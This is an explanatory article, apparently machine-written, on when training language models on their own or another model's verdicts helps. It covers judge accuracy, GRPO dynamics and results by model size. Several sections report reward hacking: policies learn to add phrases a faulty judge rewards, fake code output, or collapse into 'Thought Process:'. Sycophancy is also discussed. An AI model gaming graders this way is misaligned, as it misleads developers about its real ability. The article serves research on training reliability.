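# Capability thresholds for self-critique and AI-feedback training

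## How a model is improved with its own feedback

Self-critique and AI-feedback training use a language model's evaluations to improve a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The model answers a question, and then the same model or a second one grades the answer, compares it with another, or describes what is wrong with it. Developers use the result to correct the answer or to train the model further. This saves human annotators much of the work, and it has worked in many larger models. In small models it often fails: accuracy falls, outputs become repetitive, or the model learns to get better grades without giving better answers. A capability threshold is the level of a measured ability above which a feedback method helps and below which it has no effect or does harm.

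Expert annotation is expensive, and Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that human feedback may also stop being informative once a model has caught up with the people who give it. They define self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision. A teacher model or a separate grader may take part, provided that nobody has to step in while the process runs. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that the field uses "self-" terms for very different ambitions. They define improvement as a system producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". They trace the field's characteristic failures to this dependence on an evaluator.

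The policy is the model being trained, which produces the answers. The judge, which many papers call the "verifier", is the model that grades them. When one model does both, its grades are self-feedback.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Pre-training, the long first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then runs on into the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. The first part of that further training is instruction tuning, which trains the model on questions paired with good answers until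 it replies in the same format. Developers usually go on to preference training, in which the model learns which of two replies is better, and to reinforcement learning, in which its replies receive a numerical reward.

A model acting as a judge has to follow an instruction such as "say whether this solution is correct", and base models do that unreliably. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) therefore used instruction-tuned models. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used base models with a few worked examples in the prompt, to keep the effects of later training out of its measurements. These two studies are the main evidence on where self-feedback begins to work, but their numbers are hard to compare directly because they used different kinds of model.

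### One question through the loop

A bakery makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters of them in the morning and 5 more in the afternoon. How many are left? The right answer is 7.

The loop starts by sampling eight answers from the policy, with some randomness in the choice of words, so the workings differ. Suppose four end in 7. Three subtract a quarter of the rolls instead of three quarters and end in 31. One leaves out the afternoon and ends in 12.

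The judge then reads each working, with no answer key, and marks it correct or incorrect. Suppose it accepts three of the four right answers and one of the four wrong ones. The policy's accuracy was 50%, and accuracy among the accepted answers is 75%. Song and colleagues call the difference, here 25 points, the generation-verification gap. A judge that accepted two right and two wrong answers would produce no gap, and one that accepted one right and three wrong would lower accuracy to 25%. Developers can get the verdict by reading the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct", by asking for reasoning followed by a score from 1 to 10, or by running a knockout tournament between answers. Qi and colleagues asked the judge the same question several times and discarded any answer on which its verdicts were too evenly split.

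Revision is optional. If the judge writes that one of the answers of 31 subtracted only a quarter of the rolls, the policy might rewrite its working and reach 7. It might also abandon a right answer if the judge wrongly objects to its working.

Finally, the developers update the policy's weights to make answers like the accepted ones more probable, then repeat the loop with the updated model. According to Song and colleagues, a round needs answers that vary in quality, a judge whose verdicts are informative, and an update that faithfully reproduces the filtered answers. The policy's gain is then at least the generation-verification gap minus the error of the update. In their experiments on school mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. After one round, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved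 by more than the gap allowed, because training had taught them to put the answer in the format that the scoring program expected. A rise in accuracy after self-training is therefore weak evidence that the model judged well.

### Turning verdicts into changed weights

The simplest method trains the policy on the accepted answers as though a person had written them. Two other methods recur in the experiments on thresholds.

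Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs. From the bakery question it could take an accepted working that ends in 7 as the preferred answer, *y<sub>w</sub>*, and a rejected one that ends in 31 as the dispreferred answer, *y<sub>l</sub>*. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

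where *x* is the question, π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a frozen reference copy, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the preference counts. If the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference, both values of *h* begin at zero and the loss at about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the dispreferred one. An older procedure first trains a separate reward model to predict people's rankings and then trains the policy against it. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO, which needs no reward model, as much easier to implement and tune.

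Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older algorithm, with lower memory needs. It compares each answer with the others that the policy gave to the same question. Answer *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the eight bakery rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1 and each rejected one −1. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, while a penalty keeps the policy from moving far from its starting point. The wrong answer that the judge accepted therefore becomes more probable, along with the three right ones.

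*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training, no matter how many of the answers were wrong. This happens often with weak policies, because all their samples may fail on a hard question. A judge that accepts everything causes the same problem on easy questions too.

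### The main methods

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback used while a model is answering, which improves only that answer, from feedback used during training, which changes every later answer. Self-refinement is the first kind, because the model criticises and rewrites its answer without changing its weights. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes refinement as turning a response *r*<sub>0</sub> into *r*<sub>1</sub>, and self-improvement as turning a model *m*<sub>0</sub> into *m*<sub>1</sub>. The best-known self-refinement method, Self-Refine, gives one model three prompts, which *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists as generation, feedback and refinement.

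In training on self-judged preferences, one model writes answers and grades them. The grades determine which answer in each pair is preferred, and DPO or a similar method updates the model's weights using these pairs. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, the model criticises and revises its answers against a written list of principles, and the results become training material. This needs less human labelling, but the model's behaviour then depends on how good the principles are.

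Some methods don't use an explicit verdict. A majority-vote reward favours every answer that agrees with the most common one. In the bakery example, 7 has four votes and 31 has three, so the vote rewards the correct answer. If one of the 7s had been a 31, training would have reinforced the mistake. A confidence reward favours answers to which the model itself gives high probability. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all such rewards end in sharpening, which moves probability onto answers the model already favours and adds no new ability. In their experiments, accuracy rose at first and later fell. How soon it fell depended on the model's starting confidence and how well that confidence matched correctness.

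In self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher, but the teacher gets extra information. Usually the student sees only the problem, while the teacher also sees a verified solution, according to *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback as the extra information. In its small demonstration, a model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and its code includes *n*. The feedback is "Don't include n." The same model then rereads its code with this feedback and assigns lower probabilities to the few tokens (words or word fragments) where the mistake lies. Training moves the student towards these new probabilities, so it learns both that the answer was wrong and which part to change.

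The judge can also be a different model from the one being trained, so a weak policy can still be graded well. In 2023 Lee and colleagues replaced human annotators with AI judges in preference training, which made it much easier to collect preferences at scale. Tayal and colleagues report that models trained specifically as critics consistently give better feedback than a model that critiques its own output.

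### How the loop degenerates

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's outputs. After several rounds of training, a policy might open every reply with "Great question!" and give the same answer to different problems on the same topic. This can happen even as scores rise. Song and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. Over successive rounds, it rose for small *k* and fell for large *k*, because the typical answer improved while rare correct answers disappeared.

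Model collapse is the progressive decline of a model trained on its own output. For example, a model might repeatedly write a thousand arithmetic problems and train on them. Problems about tides or remainders, rare at first, would soon vanish, followed by fractions, and after ten rounds only garbled shopping sums would remain. He et al. use the term differently, for the breakdown that follows early gains when a model trains on its own confidence.

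Reward hacking raises the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. If the judge tends to accept workings that end with "I have checked this twice", the policy learns to add that sentence to the answer 31. Training on human feedback had already produced both reward hacking and mode collapse before AI feedback was used. The particular danger of AI feedback is that the judge and policy may share weights, which makes the judge likely to miss the policy's errors. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop, in which training reinforces the mistakes the model makes with the most confidence.

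Sycophancy means favouring what a user or judge wants to hear over what is true. For example, a model correctly answers 7, the user replies "I think it's 31", and the model apologises and agrees. Training on critiques can teach this habit, because the model may learn to follow them even when they are mistaken.

### What "capability" can mean

Claims about thresholds refer to at least four different quantities. Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in the model. Pre-training compute is the amount of calculation used in the first stage of training, and it grows with both the parameter count and the amount of text. Task accuracy is the share of questions the policy answers correctly. Judging skill is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

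Larger models are not always more accurate. Qi and colleagues tested models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0% of them, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, more than three times the size, solved 26.4%. The larger model did better on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by 94.8% to 89.2%. Training can also change a model's accuracy without changing its size. Lambert reports that the average score of a small model, OLMoE, on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid little more than the post-training, the stages after pre-training.

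Models of the same size can also differ in pre-training compute and in how much they improve. Llama-2 7B, which had comparatively little pre-training compute, gained nothing under nearly every judging method that Song and colleagues tried, while Qwen-2 7B gained between 2 and 5 points under each of three methods. The two families were trained on different data, so compute may not be the whole explanation.

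The largest gap is between a model's ability to answer questions and its ability to judge answers. In tests by Song and colleagues, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but filtering its answers by its own judgments added less than one point, because checking a trivia answer requires the same fact as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model was right only 9% of the time, but filtering added 17 points, because a finished grid is easy to check against the rules. This checking was easy only for the largest models, however. The 7B version solved 2% of the puzzles and gained nothing from checking its own answers.

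A threshold could be an absolute size or score that every model must reach, or a condition on how the judge compares with a particular policy on a particular task. When Song and colleagues paired different models as policy and judge, the generation-verification gap grew with the judge's pre-training compute and shrank as the policy's increased. It shrank because a stronger policy makes errors that are harder to spot. A judge that is good enough for one policy may therefore be too weak for a better one.

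Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs a starting accuracy of roughly 30% on their puzzles to improve with its own feedback, but the evidence for that figure is thin. Their 1B model started at 7.8%, rose to 8.4% in one of four single-round settings, and fell in the other three. The 4B model rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, and they tested no Gemma model between those two sizes. When an answer key replaced the 1B model's own verdicts, it reached 12.5%, so it could learn from these puzzles, and its own judging was much of what held it back. They also note that other groups have improved models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with self-generated signals, and they suspect that the outcome depends heavily on the task and the model family.

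## How accurate a judge must be before training on its verdicts helps

Training on a judge's verdicts helps only if the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Simple algebra proves this rule for filtering answers with yes-or-no verdicts. The rule also holds for reinforcement learning if the judge's mistakes are random. But real mistakes usually follow a pattern that the policy can learn, so a judge that meets this condition before training may still ruin the policy.

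### The gain from filtering

The generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues measure is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the policy's answers.

Two numbers describe a yes/no judge: the share of right answers it accepts, *a<sub>R</sub>*, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, *a<sub>W</sub>*. Youden's index, a measure of yes/no tests that dates from 1950, is the difference between them:

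$$J = a_R - a_W$$

A perfect judge has a *J* of 1. A judge that guesses at random, or accepts everything, has a *J* of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative *J*.

Let *p* be the policy's accuracy. The judge accepts a share *a* = *p a<sub>R</sub>* + (1 − *p*) *a<sub>W</sub>* of all answers, and a share *p a<sub>R</sub>* / *a* of those are right. The gap is therefore

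$$\frac{p\,a_R}{a} - p = \frac{p\,(a_R - a)}{a} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,J}{a}$$

because *a<sub>R</sub>* − *a* equals (1 − *p*)*J*. Unless the policy is always right or always wrong, every factor except *J* is positive, so the gain has the same sign as *J*.

Suppose the policy is right 30% of the time and gives 100 answers. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones (*J* = 0.2) keeps 24 right and 42 wrong, so accuracy among the kept answers rises to 36.4%. If the judge instead accepts only 50% of right answers (*J* = −0.1), it keeps 15 right and 42 wrong, and accuracy falls to 26.3%.

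The share of a judge's verdicts that are correct is a poor guide to whether training on them will help. With the same policy, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones is correct only 41% of the time, yet filtering with it raises answer accuracy from 30% to 32.5%. A judge that accepts 10% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones is correct about 65% of the time, mostly because it rejects nearly 90% of answers, but filtering with it lowers answer accuracy to 26.3%.

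*J* also determines only the direction of the change. A strict judge that accepts 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.09, but 81% of the answers it keeps are right. However, it keeps fewer than four answers in a hundred. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of judge errors and found conflicting advice on whether to aim for a high *J* or for few wrong acceptances.

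A judge with a negative *J* still provides useful information. Song and colleagues note that developers who have a small set of questions with known answers can measure the bias and reverse the verdicts. Without such a set, they cannot tell whether *J* is positive or negative.

### How verdicts move the policy under GRPO

GRPO also learns from the rejected answers, which filtering discards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how the share of wrong answers changes in GRPO when the judge makes random mistakes. A right answer gets a reward of 1 with probability *a<sub>R</sub>* and a wrong one with probability *a<sub>W</sub>*, so right answers get *J* = *a<sub>R</sub>* − *a<sub>W</sub>* more on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the average advantage is *J*/σ higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the bakery example, the average advantage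 is +0.5 for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones, and the difference of 1 equals *J* (0.5) divided by σ (0.5).

If *b* is the share of the policy's answers to a question that are wrong, then

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. While the policy still gives both right and wrong answers, *J* alone decides the direction:

- When *J* is above zero, wrong answers become rarer and accuracy climbs towards 100%.
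- When *J* is zero, training has no direction, and accuracy only drifts with the luck of sampling.
- When *J* is below zero, wrong answers take over and accuracy falls towards zero.

Rad and colleagues call the boundary at *J* = 0 a phase transition, because crossing it reverses the outcome.

Under this equation the strict judge is only slightly better. For a policy that is right 30% of the time, *J*/σ is 0.48 for the strict judge and 0.42 for the one that accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The strict judge would also reject every answer in about three-quarters of groups of eight, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal.

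Rad and colleagues tested how accurate verdicts must be for training to help, using Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs, supplied the true verdicts. The researchers flipped verdicts at random, at fixed rates, and trained the model five times at each setting for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

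| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change agrees with the equation at every setting. Accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones at the same *J*. The fall at −0.1 was far steeper than the rise at 0.3, and the judge may not be the only cause. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, so some right answers lost their reward.

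### "Rate, not fate" and its limits

According to the equation, any judge with a positive *J* eventually brings the policy to the same accuracy as a perfect judge would. Noise only slows learning, so a *J* of 0.5 means roughly twice as many steps, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". Their experiment is consistent with this prediction but too short to confirm it. After 1,410 steps the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether more training would have closed the gap.

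The result also depends on leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, training stops where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower *J* puts this point closer to the starting model. More steps then don't make up for a noisy judge. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), who trained with such a penalty for a fixed number of passes over the data, lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points to random flips, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from their switching off the limit that normally keeps each update small.

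A second limit is that the policy itself needs some minimum ability, even when the judge is perfect. If every answer the policy gives to a question is wrong, *b* is 1, the right side of the equation is zero, and nothing changes. A yes/no verdict can make a right answer more probable only after the policy has produced one, because the verdict doesn't reveal what the right answer is. Learning is also slow when right answers are rare. Under the equation, a policy trained with a perfect judge learns about 45 times more slowly at 2% accuracy than at 50%.

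However, the equation treats each question separately, while a real policy uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on easy questions could raise accuracy on a hard one from zero to a level high enough for the judge's verdicts to be useful. Song and colleagues considered this possible but saw no sign of it in their experiments.

### Questions on which the judge is worse than chance

A *J* of 0.2 over a whole set of questions could come from 0.6 on one half and −0.2 on the other. Such a split is quite likely, because judges tend to fail on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which a judge with no answer key rejected 0.6% of the right answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter.

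Song and colleagues measured how much the gap varies between questions. When Qwen-1.5 7B judged its own school arithmetic by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", the gap averaged 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 15.8. When it reasoned first and then gave a yes/no verdict, the gap averaged 4.1 points with a standard deviation of 6.2. Because both standard deviations are larger than the averages, filtering probably lowered accuracy on some questions. This may be one reason rare right answers disappear over several rounds while average accuracy rises.

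Good verdicts on most questions can outweigh reversed verdicts on the rest, evidently because skills carry over from one question to another. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed every reward on 40% of the training questions, so that *J* was close to −1 on those and close to 1 on the others. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When half of the questions were reversed, the average *J* was zero and the model learned nothing. The share of reversed questions that training can tolerate also depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where the average *J* was still 0.4.

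Accuracy can also rise when *J* is zero. Shao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the update rule strengthens a style of reasoning that Qwen already tends to use. Another is that Qwen's training data included the test, since the model could reproduce the rest of more than half the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. The cause is still disputed, but a better score on an old benchmark does not prove that the judge was informative.

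### Mistakes the policy can learn to trigger

Random mistakes treat all wrong answers alike. A judge that always accepts a certain phrase gives the policy something to learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such mistakes with sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They took an exact checker, added one fault at a time, and trained two small models against it. The results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which began at 20.6%, were:

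| Fault in the judge | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

With the "Certainly" fault, the policy began its answers with that word and usually still did the sum correctly. The judge soon accepted almost every answer, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward and learning stalled. With the "python" fault, the policy wrote something that looked like code and then made up the code's output.

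Youden's index does not predict the collapse. The faulty judge accepted every right answer, so its *J* could never fall below zero during training. The equation assumes that a judge treats all wrong answers alike, but this judge rewarded one kind of wrong answer as highly as a right one, and that kind was much easier to produce.

Egashira and colleagues then trained the other model, OLMo3-7B, against 51 three-word triggers. The outcome was mostly predictable from how often the policy used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Accuracy collapsed when the judge rewarded a common phrase that tended to appear in bad answers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's outputs, so the judge's *J* began above 0.8, yet accuracy ended at 2%. Answers containing "Let me verify" were equally bad, but the phrase appeared in only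 5.9% of outputs. The policy stopped using it during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes can still do more damage. Judges that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but they did more damage, possibly because they taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Rejecting right answers was much less harmful, even in an extreme case. When the judge rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. A policy can adapt to a judge that is too strict about form, because a right answer in another form still earns the reward. But if the judge rejects every answer on some topic, the policy learns nothing about that topic.

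Using the exact checker for one step in ten was enough to rescue the runs that had stalled, but the runs that had collapsed needed it for one step in two.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Unlike Egashira and colleagues, who planted their faults, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults already present in a widely used set of tests. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, comes with about three tests per exercise, and some wrong programs pass them. A later project added about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 exercises. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added ones. Each version ran five times for 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main question and the analysis before collecting the data.

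During training, the leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the stricter ones. On 292 new problems, scored with the added tests, the model trained on the stricter tests did only 0.20 points better. The 90% interval for this difference was −0.42 to 0.74, well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

Some wrong programs were still rewarded, however. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these and judged 48% to be truly wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faulty added tests or mismatched conventions. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow during training, or in 800-step runs with two other model families, although one of those comparisons was too small to rule out a modest rise. The models were already writing the same kinds of wrong program before training.

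These tests are much better than chance at telling right programs from wrong ones, so the absence of collapse is consistent with a positive *J*. The kind of fault probably matters too, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise is usually no use on the next, whereas a word such as "Certainly" earns a reward on every prompt. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so the result is weak evidence about stronger policies or longer tasks, where there may be more to exploit.

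A check that took little compute predicted which exercises would produce undeserved rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the added ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with undeserved rewards during training.

### When noisy rewards did lasting damage

Language-model judges are easier to exploit than test suites because the same exploit often works on every question. In one training run by Zhao and colleagues (2026), included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. Eventually 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Li, Wu and Liu (2026) trained a policy on mathematics against a yes/no judge ten times. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the habit was established within about 170 steps.

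Damage can also occur without any trick. Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more, by up to 9.8 points on average over five mathematics tests. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training. This is the most worrying result for self-feedback, because it resembles the self-confirming loop that Chen and colleagues describe. Cai and colleagues (2026) found losses outside the training task. After training with noisy rewards, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

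Yan and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring a threshold directly. Judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Accuracy and *J* are different quantities, so these figures can be much higher than the rule *J* > 0 might suggest. If 80% of a policy's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate but has a *J* of zero. The 81% figure does not necessarily apply to other policies or tasks.

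A judge's *J* also changes during training, because the policy's answers change. Zhou and colleagues tested a judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. It therefore accepted 83% of the strong model's wrong answers, so its *J* on that model is positive only if it accepted more than 83% of the right ones. They compared separate models and did not follow a single policy through training, so the size of the effect in a real training run is uncertain. A majority vote also acts as a judge and can deteriorate in the same way. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

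### Varied answers and a faithful update

Even a good judge helps only if the policy produces both right and wrong answers. The formula for the gap contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when half of the answers are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Filtering has no effect if the policy always writes its single most probable answer. Training itself reduces the variety of answers. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the right solution that is most common at the start gradually replaces the other right solutions, even with a perfect judge.

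The policy can lose the gain from filtering if the update doesn't fully match it to the filtered answers. The judge with a *J* of 0.2 added 6.4 points, so a policy that scores more than 6.4 points below the filtered answers after the update ends the round worse than it began.

### A model of how improvement slows down

Youden's index describes a judge at one moment. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model a whole run of self-training. They follow two quantities: *U<sub>s</sub>*, the policy's uncertainty about an ordinary answer, and *U<sub>v</sub>*, its uncertainty about the best of several answers after it has judged them. Both fall during training:

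$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E$$

Here *E* is a driving force that grows with the solver-verifier gap, *U<sub>s</sub>* − *U<sub>v</sub>*. Because α is larger than β, ordinary answers catch up with the selected ones, the force weakens, and improvement levels off along an exponential curve. A larger initial gap leads to lower final uncertainty. Curves of this shape closely fit the results of training Phi-4-mini for ten rounds, and the model's accuracy on the competition problems it trained on rose from 30.3% to 45.1%.

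This lets developers estimate from the first few rounds how much further self-training will go. It cannot show how accurate a judge must be, because the equations assume that the selected answers are better. The selected answers also score better partly because the measure and the selection both favour low uncertainty. A policy that grew more confident in its mistakes would therefore appear to improve.

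Sun and colleagues also added answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-training alone, this raised final accuracy on competition problems by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On school arithmetic, where self-training had already brought both models within three points of DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.8. Whether the outside answers came early or late in training made little difference.

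## How well small and large models judge their own answers

The smallest language models judge their own answers little better than chance, but there is no single size at which judging becomes useful. On school arithmetic, models with 1.5 to 2 billion parameters gained from filtering their own answers. On small sudoku puzzles, only some models of about 70 billion parameters clearly gained, and on trivia no model gained as much as one point. Later studies found useful self-judging in a 9-billion-parameter model and almost none in some strong reasoning models.

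### School arithmetic

Song and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements. They used base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to each of 1,320 GSM8K questions and graded every answer once.

The model gave the kinds of grades described earlier. When the grade was the probability of the word "Correct", the filter kept either the top-ranked answers to each question or every answer above a fixed probability. The model wrote up to 50 words of reasoning before giving a yes/no verdict or a score.

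The table shows some of the results. The probability column includes only the top fifth of the answers to each question, and the score columns include only answers that scored at least 8.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in points, by probability | Gap in points, by score | Relative gap, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.6% |
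| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 5.3 | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 4.9 | 3.4 | 12.2% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.4 | 2.1 | 14.3% |

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, reporting that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B show no positive gap under nearly all kinds of grade. Their full results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Llama-2 7B gained a little over 2 points when the filter kept the top-ranked answers, and at most one point otherwise. Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.8 points when the filter kept answers with a probability above 0.7, but lost 6.6 points with a cut-off of 0.8. A developer without an answer key could not have known which cut-off to choose, so such gains are hard to use.

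The probability grade was also unreliable in some larger models. With the top fifth of answers kept, Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points, but it gained 1.8 points when it reasoned before giving a yes/no verdict. Nearly every medium-sized and large model had a positive gap when it reasoned before grading.

### Why only the relative gap grows with compute

The absolute gap does not grow steadily with size. In the Qwen-2 family, the gap by score was 2.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 72 billion. The larger model was wrong only 18% of the time, so even a perfect judge could have added no more than 18 points, compared with 51 for the smaller one. Its remaining mistakes were also harder to spot. Song and colleagues therefore divide the gap on each question by the room left for improvement, and average the results:

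$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{\text{accuracy of accepted answers} - p}{1 - p}$$

where *p* is the policy's accuracy on the question. Measured this way with scores from 1 to 10, the gap grew roughly in line with the logarithm of pre-training compute, so each doubling of compute added about the same amount. That amount differed between families. Each trend rests on only three to seven models, and one of them broke the pattern: Qwen-1.5 7B had a smaller relative gap than the 4B version.

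Part of this growth is arithmetic. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 10% of the time, filtering with this judge closes 3% of the distance to perfect accuracy. If the policy is right 80% of the time, filtering closes 21% of it. The relative gap can therefore grow even if the judge's acceptance rates never change.

There is stronger evidence that larger models judge better. They produced larger gaps with the same policy, and their different kinds of grade agreed more. In Qwen-1.5 0.5B, the probability, the yes/no verdict and the score were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the grades were mostly noise. In the 72B version, the correlations were between 0.42 and 0.44. Because the agreement was only partial, combining the grades helped. Keeping only the answers that passed all three filters raised the gap of Qwen-1.5 7B to 9.1 points,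 from 7.5 with its best single filter.

### Trivia

Song and colleagues also gave 21 models 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions. The models answered between 6% and 46% correctly. The largest gain from filtering was 0.8 points, and some models lost accuracy. The researchers tried only the probability grade here, so they did not test whether reasoning would help.

Their explanation, that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it, does not always hold. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All eight learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and in most the difference disappeared with further training. A model that has been trained on a fact only a few times may therefore be able to check it but not recall it.

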